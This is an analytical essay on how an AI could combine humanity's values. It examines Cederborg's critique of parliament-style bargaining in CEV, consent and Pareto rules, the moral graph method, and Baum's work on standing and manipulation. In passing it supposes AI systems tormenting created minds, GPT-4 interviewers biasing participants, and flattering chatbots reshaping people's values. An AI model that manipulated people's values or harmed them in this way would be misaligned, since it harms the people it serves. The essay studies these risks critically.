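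As in Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins. The disagreement point, meaning the outcome they expect if bargaining fails, is therefore that one randomly chosen person becomes dictator.

Suppose that a few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. This is a sincere moral belief, so a ban on empty threats would not affect it. The bargaining then goes as follows:

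1. The fanatics' delegates plan to vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise, because they think even a few votes give it some chance of happening.
2. The heretics' delegates think so too. A very capable AI could devise something so terrible that even a small chance of it matters more to them than almost anything else.
3. The fanatics would rather have a near-certain milder punishment than a small chance of the worst one, so they are willing to trade.
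4. The heretics' delegates can remove the risk only by voting for the milder punishment as well.
5. Nearly everyone votes for the milder punishment, so it wins and the AI carries it out.

The heretics had enough votes to win outright, but their delegates didn't know that the largest number of votes would decide.

The punishment is mild only by comparison, since the heretics will accept it as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10^15 new minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10^15 years. Cederborg considers such a result far worse than human extinction.

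*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) adds that the more harm people want to do, the more influence they gain. If Bill wants everyone else to suffer terribly, his delegate can ask for much more in return for dropping the idea than if Bill wanted them to suffer only a little.

### How small a group is enough

A short calculation shows how quickly this advantage grows. Let the harm-seeking group's share of the population be w. Everyone else values a good future at 1, an empty one at 0, and the future the group wants at −H. If there is no deal, the others expect

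(1 − w) × 1 − w × H = 1 − w(1 + H).

The others will accept any certain outcome that is better for them than this, so the group can make them give up as much as w(1 + H). A group that would leave the others with nothing has an H of zero and can demand exactly its share, w. The table shows what happens when a group with 4% support wants an outcome that is worse for the others than nothing.

| How bad the group's wish is for the others (H) | What the others expect without a deal | What the group can demand |
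|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 4% of the good future |
| 1 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 24 | 0 | All of it |
| 100 | −3.04 | All of it, plus harm about 3 times as bad as the good future is good |
| 1,000 | −39.04 | All of it, plus harm about 39 times as bad |

The group can take everything once

H > (1 − w)/w.

This threshold is 24 for 4% of the population and 99 for 1%. Under the zero disagreement point, by contrast, a group that wanted something worse got a smaller part of it.

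If the group wants the exact reverse of what everyone else wants, the demands in the table are also the least it would accept. It would prefer its imagined 4% chance of getting everything to any smaller concession. If its members also want other things, such as control of distant galaxies, both sides may prefer a deal in which nobody gets hurt. Under that deal, the group would still gain a lot from having wanted to hurt people.

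Suppose two people campaign against factory farming, and one of them also wants everyone who has ever eaten meat to suffer for it. The parliament gives the vengeful campaigner more bargaining power than the one who only wants to close the farms. Yudkowsky's example of a small group that protects animals still works when nobody in the parliament wants to do serious harm, but when somebody does, the people who care about animals have to make concessions to that person, as everyone else does.

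Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection in a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023. He gave the example of 1% of people who would sincerely like to create a hell for everybody else. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, these people "can steal the entire future". Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to start bargaining from a random dictator. He added that anyone who might miss the point, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

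The entry dates from 2016, so the flaw remained in a fairly well-known proposal for about seven years. Others made the same choice. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, by the AI safety researcher davidad, recommends Nash bargaining among everyone with a stake in an AI's plans, with a random dictator as the disagreement point.

### Whether enough harm-seekers would remain

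The smaller the group of people who want everyone else to suffer, the worse the threat it needs to take everything. One person in a thousand could do it if H were above 999, and one in a million could if H were above 999,999. One reply is that very few people sincerely want this, which helps, but Cederborg thinks a powerful AI could always come up with a bad enough threat.

That depends on how people's values work. For humans today, the worst pain seems much more intense than the greatest pleasure, but designed minds might be able to feel both equally strongly. If H were then about 1, a group with 4% support could demand only 8% of the future. However, people would also have to care about pain and pleasure equally. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for torture would still give in to a small chance of it.

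A developer could instead cap H, so that no outcome counts as more than, say, 10 times as bad as a good future is good. A group of 1% could then demand 11%, and a group of 0.1% could demand about 1%. But the cap would weaken reformers who object to something terrible, because the AI would treat it as no worse than many lesser harms.

Another reply relies on extrapolation. People who say that heretics deserve eternal torture may be confused about the facts or never have properly imagined such torture, and could give up the idea if they understood more. If a harm-seeking group made up 4% of the population and 99% of its members gave up the idea, the rest would be 0.04% of the population, and the threshold would rise from 24 to 2,499.

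Cederborg doubts that learning facts would change everyone's deepest values, and warns against designing the extrapolation to guarantee that it does. An AI that rewrote a fanatic's morality until it was harmless would no longer be reporting what that person wants. Nobody has extrapolated a person in this way, so there is no evidence on how many people would keep harmful wishes. The merchant of 1787 might likewise have still wanted the profits after learning everything about the slave ships.

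In his entry, Yudkowsky considers an even worse case, in which 90% of people turn out to be happy to create artificial people and hurt them. He proposes a check by the people who contributed to the AI project. The AI would extrapolate their wishes too, weighted by how much each person contributed, and let them approve or reject the plan made for everybody. If they rejected it, the AI would make a new plan that left out anyone who, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's welfare. If the contributors rejected that plan too, the AI would shut down.

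This exclusion test suits the problem better than a minimum level of support, because it depends on what people would do to others, not on how many agree with them. It would admit reformers who act out of concern for others and exclude people who enjoy cruelty. Fanatics who believe that punishment is good for heretics' souls are harder to classify. The test also runs only if the contributors object to the first plan. They would surely object to the punishments Cederborg describes, which they would suffer too, but slave traders contributing to the project in 1787 might have approved a plan that continued the trade.

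Cederborg argues that such checks might not work, so they are no reason to aim for a goal that would be terrible if the AI achieved it. They also don't help anyone choose a better goal.

Others think the question matters little because developers are more likely to build AI that follows instructions. Cederborg replies that people could still use such an AI to build one that acts for humanity, as Yudkowsky's plan assumes, and would then need to know what to ask for.

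### Dropping the lottery

The simplest fix is to tell the delegates that the option with the most votes wins. A small group of fanatics would then have nothing to bargain with, but a united majority could do whatever it liked.

In Cederborg's example, 51% of people agree about everything and have a slight preference for the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Because they win every head-to-head vote, any AI that always chooses the Condorcet winner would do it. In ordinary politics, a narrow majority that tried this would risk a civil war and have to overcome courts and constitutional limits. A powerful enough AI could do it for them without effort or risk on their part.

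The lottery would have prevented this. Suppose the 51% value a pleasant future at 1, and hurting the others adds 0.01. If they are sure of winning, they can get 1.01. If they expect a lottery in which a win for the others leaves them with nothing, their expected value is 0.51 × 1.01, or about 0.52. A future that is pleasant for everyone is worth 1 to them, so they will agree to it.

The lottery therefore protects large minorities from a majority that barely cares about hurting them, but it exposes everyone to small minorities that care a great deal about hurting others. A majority that agrees about everything may be as rare as Cederborg's fanatics, but majorities often overlook wrongs. Without the lottery, reformers would again have no influence until they had persuaded about half the population.

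Yudkowsky's note rejects the random dictator as a starting point for bargaining, but it does not reject bargaining itself. Another option is to start from the zero disagreement point, which avoids both results in the simplest cases. However, its limit on harm applies to the other parties as a whole, so one person or a small group among them could still lose almost everything.

### Allowing only changes that make nobody worse off

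When Cederborg raised the problem with davidad's list, davidad replied that the random dictator should only be able to choose among Pareto improvements, meaning changes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence. Torturing heretics would make them worse off, so the dictator could not choose it.

Cederborg argues that among billions of people, there would be no changes that make no one worse off. A man called Bob, for example, might believe that any AI with power over the world has a duty to punish heretics. He would consider a future run by an AI that neglects this duty worse than one with no AI, whatever he got in return. Punishing a heretic would make the heretic worse off, and not doing so would make Bob worse off, so these two people are enough to rule out everything the AI could do.

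A commenter on Cederborg's post offered a counterexample with ten people and a machine that can make 20 cakes. Nine are heretics who just want cake. The tenth is a fanatic who also wants cake, but he dislikes each cake a heretic gets as much as he likes each cake he gets himself. If he gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, he is ahead by 11 − 9 = 2, and everyone is better off. The commenter pointed out that fanatics and heretics already trade in real life, so gains of this kind must exist.

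The example also shows how much the rule rewards spite. An even split of two cakes each would leave the fanatic at 2 − 18 = −16, so the rule forbids it. The heretics can have cake only if the fanatic, who is one person in ten, gets at least half of it.

Cederborg replied that nobody can get Bob to agree by offering him cake. The commenter came to agree that Bob can block everything if the comparison is with a world without superintelligence, and suggested instead comparing each change with a world where the AI exists but does nothing. Cederborg answered that somebody else might not think that an AI that never acts is in charge of anything, and would object only once it acted.

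This kind of deadlock can arise without hatred. In another of Cederborg's examples, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion care about the same pile of stones. The stones first belonged to a Middle Kingdom temple, and builders later reused them for a New Kingdom temple, which is now also in ruins. One man believes that an AI able to rebuild the older temple must do so, and the other believes the same about the newer one. Almost nobody else minds which temple the AI rebuilds, but each man would rather see the stones destroyed by accident than used for the wrong temple.

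The argument works only if there are people whom no offer could satisfy, and it is hard to know whether any would remain after extrapolation. But one such person in eight billion would be enough, and even if there were none, the rule would still favour stubborn people. It would also have let any slave trader who refused compensation block the abolition of the slave trade, since abolition made traders worse off.

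### Adding up rescaled preferences

A developer could avoid bargaining by scoring every outcome for every person and choosing the outcome with the highest total. People with extreme scores would dominate unless the AI first rescaled everyone's scores so that they varied by the same amount. Ecoffet and Lehman's second method rescales the scores of moral theories this way.

Cederborg shows that when the AI rescales each person's scores to a standard deviation of 1, it gives enormous power to anyone who cares about exactly one outcome. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and one person scores one outcome 1 and all the others 0. The standard deviation of these scores is about 1/√N, so after rescaling, the gap between that person's favourite and everything else is about √N. For an ordinary person who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half, the gap is only 2.

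With a million outcomes, the single-minded person's gap is about 1,000, so they can outvote nearly 500 ordinary people. For them to outvote eight billion, there would need to be about 2.6 × 10^20 outcomes. There could be that many because the outcomes include every successor AI that the first one could build. Cederborg describes one family of designs in which each person's delegate gets any number of votes up to 10^20, so two delegates alone allow about 10^40 combinations.

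This person need not hate anyone, but they would get the outcome they want even if everyone else considered it the worst possible one. Reformers wouldn't benefit, because people who want to end slavery, for example, would accept any of the countless futures without it, so their scores look like an ordinary person's.

### Ignoring unwelcome wishes about other people

In the 2023 post, Cederborg suggests limiting which preferences the AI takes into account. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless the preference reflects concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI counting it. Everyone else would have the same protection.

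This consent rule removes the fanatics' threat. Their delegates can't vote to hurt heretics, because that wish is about the heretics, who don't approve. Nobody has to make concessions to stop them. In the calculation above, H falls to zero, and the group still has its 4% share to use for other things.

The consent rule also changes what kind of AI this is. In Cederborg's 2025 example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to turn him into someone who doesn't. Dave and the others agree about everything else. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, but the consent rule would prevent this. Cederborg concludes that no AI can both follow humanity's collective wishes and give each person a real say over the wishes that concern them. On this view, CEV must be abandoned, whether or not it uses a parliament.

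Cederborg also points to a related result by the economist Amartya Sen, who proved that giving people the final say over their own affairs can conflict with what everyone prefers. Suppose there is one copy of a shocking book. Ann would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben would like to read it, but would rather Ann had to. If each decides about their own reading, Ben reads the book and Ann doesn't, although both would have preferred that Ann read it instead of Ben.

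How well the consent rule works depends on when a preference counts as being about someone. Bob could say that his wish is about the AI doing its duty, not about the heretics it would punish. The commenter suggested deleting people's wishes for others to suffer. Cederborg replied that this would miss people like Bob, and also people who want heretics to be treated in a particular way for reasons unrelated to suffering. The consent rule would miss the same people if the AI interpreted "about" too literally.

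The exception for well-being is another weak point, because persecutors have often believed they were saving their victims' souls. Cederborg says that any common-sense reading of the terms would protect people, but someone still has to decide which reading to use.

### Reformers who want to stop other people

Reformers often want to stop one person from harming another, and that wish is partly about the person doing the harm. Abolitionists, for example, wanted to keep a slave trader's ships in port. The trader would not have approved of the AI counting that wish, and it wasn't meant for his benefit. Cederborg's 2023 post doesn't discuss such cases. The table shows what the rule would do if the AI applied it literally to all living people, including the captives.

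| Wish | Whom it is about | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| The trader wants to sell the captives | The captives | No |
| An abolitionist wants the captives to go free | The captives | Yes |
| An abolitionist wants the AI to stop the trader's ships | The trader | No |
| A farmer wants to keep hens in cages | The hens | Yes |
| A campaigner wants the hens to live outdoors | The hens | Yes |
| A campaigner wants the AI to stop the farmer | The farmer | No |

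When the victims are human, the rule does much of what reformers want. It discards the slave trader's wish to sell people, however many others share it, and keeps the abolitionists' wish to free them. A majority that overlooked the wrong of slavery could not outvote the abolitionists, so the rule protects reformers better than any proportional rule does.

The AI might still have to stop the ships, and the trader would object. A looser reading of the rule would allow this by limiting the AI's goals but not the means it uses to reach them. Cederborg's example of Dave is compatible with this reading, because the group in it wants to change Dave as an end in itself. But the looser reading could also allow harmful wishes. Someone who sincerely wants a holy city free of unbelievers could describe driving them out as a means of keeping the city pure.

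Reformers who speak for animals are in a weaker position, because the rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults. A hen can't refuse the farmer's wish, so the farmer and the reformer bargain over that wish like any other disagreement. The minds that the AI creates in Cederborg's illustration would have no protection of their own either, though the rule would block a wish to torment them in order to hurt Steve.

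If the pretend lottery is still in use, these reformers are also vulnerable to the original threat. Suppose 1% of people want animals to suffer for its own sake, while another 4% care deeply about animals. If the 4% think a world full of tormented animals is more than 99 times as bad as a good future is good, they would rather give up everything than accept a 1% chance of that world. Their delegates would vote as the 1% demanded, leaving the 4% with no influence.

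Extending the rule to animals would close this gap, but somebody would have to decide what a hen would approve of. The farmer and the campaigner would give different answers, and most people in a society that eats chicken may side with the farmer.

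## The moral graph: weighting values by judged wisdom instead of headcount

The consent rule discards some wishes no matter how many people share them, but people will still disagree about the rest. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that works on giving AI human values, has proposed asking people which values are wiser instead of counting how many hold each one. A value with 4% support could then guide an AI if enough other people judged it wiser than their own.

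The institute calls its method Democratic Fine-Tuning. Researchers collect values from the public, arrange them in a "moral graph", and use the graph to fine-tune a language model.

### How an opinion becomes a value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion that people use in making choices and that matters to them for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, which is a practical criterion, and may also want one where the two of them can talk intimately, which is a value.

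The process starts with a difficult question a user might ask a chatbot. For example, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. A participant says how ChatGPT should respond, and GPT-4 interviews them about their answer. If the participant offers a slogan, GPT-4 asks what good thing lies behind it. It may also ask about a time when the participant lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

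GPT-4 turns the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can edit the card until it seems right. Two people who both say they value honesty may get different cards, because one pays attention to the limits of the evidence and the other to whether their words match their feelings.

### Judging which value is wiser

Next, GPT-4 looks for pairs of values where one might improve on the other, and writes a short story about a person who moves from one to the other. In one story, a parent shifts focus from instilling discipline to the child's curiosity. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser.

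Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser, in a given context, if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the old one. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one or balance it against other concerns. If most participants agree that someone who made this change became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. In *OpenAI x DFT*, Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) describe a stricter test, which also dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way.

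Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, which Google's founders developed for web pages. A page scores well if other high-scoring pages link to it, and a value scores well if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. They compare this to an employer who, instead of having everyone vote for a candidate, asks each person to name the best person they know, then asks that person the same question, and so on.

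To train a model, a developer would find the top value for each context and reward answers that follow it. The context can change during a conversation, for instance if the user starts to panic, and a different value would then apply.

### The trial with 500 Americans

OpenAI paid for the first trial, in 2023. The institute recruited 500 people who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. They could choose the abortion question, one about a ten-year-old who refused to do homework, or one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

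Participants disagreed less than one might expect. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, Edelman and Klingefjord dropped only two because voters disputed their direction. They also found cases where Republicans and Democrats had voted for different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either.

Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants where their own value had ended up in the graph, alongside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. Of these participants, 89% thought the position was fair. The paper's appendix treats this figure as evidence that people endorsed the winning value over their own, which is a stronger claim, because a participant could think the position was fair and still prefer their own value.

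About 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. But nobody in the trial had used a model trained on the graph, and Edelman and Klingefjord expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had consequences that some people disliked.

### From 2024 to 2026

In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to fine-tune an open model and have paid workers evaluate it. He warned that a moral graph might have to be larger than expected before it improved much on existing methods. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* is a small model fine-tuned on computer-generated conversations about values, so it is a weak test of whether the public's judgments of wisdom improve a model.

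In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper from the institute, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to apply similar ideas to markets and governments. They argue that a list of preferences leaves out people's reasons, so society's rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change of taste, while a moral graph could record why the change was an improvement. They concede that this kind of approach is still mostly theoretical. Their open questions include whether the moral graph would work with larger and more diverse populations, and how to distinguish real moral help from subtle manipulation.

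In *Model Integrity and Character* (February 2026), Klingefjord favored Anthropic's new constitution, an 84-page description of Claude's character, over OpenAI's longer list of rules. Anthropic wrote the constitution itself, so this support for character over rules doesn't depend on the public choosing the values.

The moral graph has received little outside criticism. A short forum post, *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, called it interesting for human groups but expressed doubt that the institute's work would contribute much to AI alignment.

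### View C in a moral graph

Suppose our 100 people go through this process, with 60 holding view A, 36 holding B and 4 holding C. Most of them decide that moving from A to B makes a person wiser, and so does moving from B to C. With PageRank's usual settings, C then scores 47%, B 34% and A 18%, the reverse of their order by headcount. If the developer trains only on the top-scoring value, C alone guides the model. If most people instead decide that moving from C to B and from B to A makes a person wiser, A alone guides it.

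C needs 51 votes for an arrow, the same as under majority rule, so at least 47 of the other 96 people have to agree with its four supporters. But these 47 only have to judge that a person in a story became wiser, without adopting C's view or giving up anything they want. If nobody compares A and C, C can also win through B without beating A directly.

The moral graph also removes the bargaining power that harm-seeking participants had in the parliament. If four fanatics want everyone else to suffer, the other 96 can say that this isn't wise without having to offer anything in return.

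Chance can heavily affect the results of a small trial, though. If 500 people each judge three stories, they make 1,500 judgments, which in a graph with 100 arrows is at most 15 per arrow on average. If only 40% of the population would call C wiser than B, a random group of 15 would still have about a 21% chance of producing a majority for C. Such an error could help either reformers or corrupted participants, and it would be rarer in a larger trial.

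### Whether people recognise reformers in time

The trial provides one encouraging example. Klingefjord and colleagues identified 60 interviews in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these interviews was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of them, or about 13. As the researchers added more people's judgments, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in the order by direct votes.

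A value common among people with relevant experience did better under the graph than under a simple count. But this is a single value, and many Americans already approve of autonomy, so the result doesn't show that people would recognise wisdom in a view most find absurd or threatening.

British opinion before abolition suggests that the answer depends on the story. Many Britons seem to have disapproved of slavery long before Parliament acted, so they might have agreed that a merchant who began to think about his captives had become wiser. They might not have agreed if he had also given up his business and called for a law to ruin his competitors.

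The interview can weaken a reformer's message before anyone votes on it. The institute tries to filter out ideological statements, which it defines as those meant to justify one social order over another. "Abolish the slave trade" fits this definition. An interviewer might turn it into a card about noticing who suffers for the things one buys. Many people could endorse that card, but it leaves out the demand to end the trade.

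Similarly, one participant in the trial said that abortion was murder and that the baby had a soul. After a long interview, GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their own religious beliefs. The participant objected to encouraging people to follow other religions and accepted the card only for fellow Christians. The winning value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own faith and conscience.

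Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success because the process found a personal value beneath an ideological answer. But the participant had made a claim about what abortion does to someone else, and the winning value doesn't address it. True or false, the claim dropped out of the graph without anyone showing that it was wrong. Reformers often make such claims.

### How a corrupted value could pass

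The same softening could make a corrupted view harmless or help it spread. Suppose C's four members have learned from a flattering AI companion that people outside their circle deserve no consideration. In an interview, they might say they pay attention to the people who depend on them. GPT-4 could title their card "Loyalty to those close to me" and write a story about an exhausted volunteer who learns to put her family first. Most voters might well say she became wiser. The AI will do little harm if it interprets the card as these voters do, but it may sacrifice strangers if it interprets the card as C's members do.

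Edelman and Klingefjord argue that slogans and marketing campaigns are unlikely to get through the interview, because the interviewer keeps asking what people really care about. That may stop slogans people repeat without much thought, but a person whose values have changed after a year of flattery really does care about the new values. Klingefjord and colleagues limit their claim to well-meaning participants and leave malicious ones for later work.

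The stories can also bias the results. GPT-4 writes each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants read no argument against it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may introduce bias and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. GPT-4 also chooses which values to compare, so participants may never vote on a reformer's value if the model doesn't identify a way it could be wiser.

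*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots with either a duty-based or a utilitarian outlook shifted people's moral inclinations. The researchers then had participants rate 11 proposed local policies to look for political effects. The shift makes it more worrying that a company controlling both the interviewer and the stories could influence what people value and then record the result as public wisdom.

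Edelman and Klingefjord also hope that a superintelligent AI could extend the graph with new values while people check each step. They say this would work only if the AI can't make a bad step seem good, people can still follow the reasoning, and a series of sound steps doesn't lead to a bizarre result. Small error rates would add up quickly. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being a real improvement, the chance that 20 steps in a row were all real improvements would be only 36%.

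### Three decisions that come before any vote

A cruder way to keep corrupted values out is to exclude the people who hold them. This is a decision about whose views count, which Seth Baum (2020) calls standing in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Designers also have to decide how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

Baum's main point is that designers can't leave these decisions to the public or to the AI, because nobody knows what the public wants until someone has made the decisions. When women first won the vote in the United States, for example, men cast the votes that gave it to them.

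The moral graph depends on all three decisions, and each one gives somebody a way to change the result:

| Decision | Choice in the 2023 trial | How somebody could bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 500 American adults | Admit only people who are likely to agree |
| Measurement | Interviews and stories by GPT-4 | Ask loaded questions or write one-sided stories |
| Aggregation | Votes on each arrow, then PageRank | Group or weight the votes to favour one side |

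How values are measured can by itself greatly change the results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies on how people value the future. The discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes future benefits worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future benefits worth nothing. Much of the variation seems to have come from the studies' methods.

On standing, Baum asks whether an AI should learn from serial killers and others who want to do terrible things. Some democracies already take the vote away from convicted criminals. But somebody has to define who is unfit, and ideas about madness, for example, have changed dramatically over time. Excluding convicts would also exclude some reformers, such as the suffragettes whom British courts sent to prison.

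### Telling good influence from bad

A narrower rule would exclude only people whose values somebody had manipulated. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values in a way that suits the person doing it. This includes teaching ethics and registering voters as well as spreading lies and killing opponents. Some manipulation is therefore good, so to apply the rule, a developer would need to know which influences on people's values are bad.

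Baum argues that society's combined values can't be the standard for judging persuasion that changes those values. Suppose a company's chatbots persuade 70 out of 100 people that chatbots are a good influence. If a developer then asks all 100 whether this persuasion was acceptable, most will say yes because the chatbots have already persuaded them.

In the most extreme case, somebody murders the 36 people who hold view B. A's share of the population then rises from 60% to 94%, and C's from 4% to 6%. A rule that gives standing to every living adult would still count everyone it was supposed to count. The killings would violate a law against murder, but not every country's laws come from its people. Apart from the law, the objection has to come from an ethical view that doesn't depend on what the survivors think.

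A proportional rule can even give one group a motive to kill another. Baum imagines a country that builds a powerful AI to serve everyone alive, while a rival spends its money on weapons. The rival could then kill the first country's people so that the AI would serve the rival's people instead. Past killings already affect any headcount. Indigenous peoples would probably make up a much larger part of the world's population if colonisers had not killed so many of them, and Baum notes that they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations.

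A defender of the moral graph could reply that it doesn't need an outside standard. On Taylor's account, moral learning happens in steps, and a step is good if it corrects a mistake in the previous view. People can often see this for themselves, as when they admit that a value is wiser than their own. This reply is good when their judgment is sound, but flattered people may also feel they have corrected a mistake, for example by no longer worrying about strangers. If most participants have changed in this way, the arrows will point towards the corrupted value.

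### Who would hold the power to exclude

The power to exclude would probably belong to the developer, or to a government or panel that the developer answered to. A developer could look at everyone's views, list several reasonable rules about age, criminal record or moral character, and keep the one that produced the result it wanted. Baum says designers can choose a defensible option for an indefensible reason. They could then present the result as the will of the people, as authoritarian rulers do with sham elections.

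Letting one person decide whose views count brings back the problem that pooling people's values was supposed to reduce, because one corrupted person could again have nearly all the influence. The power and flattery that come with the job could corrupt even someone who started out with good values, and outsiders could influence them through bribes or deception.

How much damage they could do depends partly on the aggregation rule. Suppose 51 people hold one view and 49 hold another. Excluding three of the 51 leaves 48 against 49, so under majority rule the other side decides everything. Under a proportional rule, the first view's influence falls only from 51% to 49.5%. In the main example, they would have to exclude 93 of the other 96 people to give C's four members a majority, which would be hard to hide, but they could silence C by excluding only those four.

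Baum suggests a hybrid that would limit the damage. The AI would mainly pursue a fixed ethical aim, such as the greatest total well-being, and follow public opinion wherever doing so would reduce well-being only slightly. Manipulating the public would then achieve less. But the developer would still have to choose the aim and decide whose well-being it covers. If it covered only humans, that decision could defeat a campaigner for caged hens before anyone voted.
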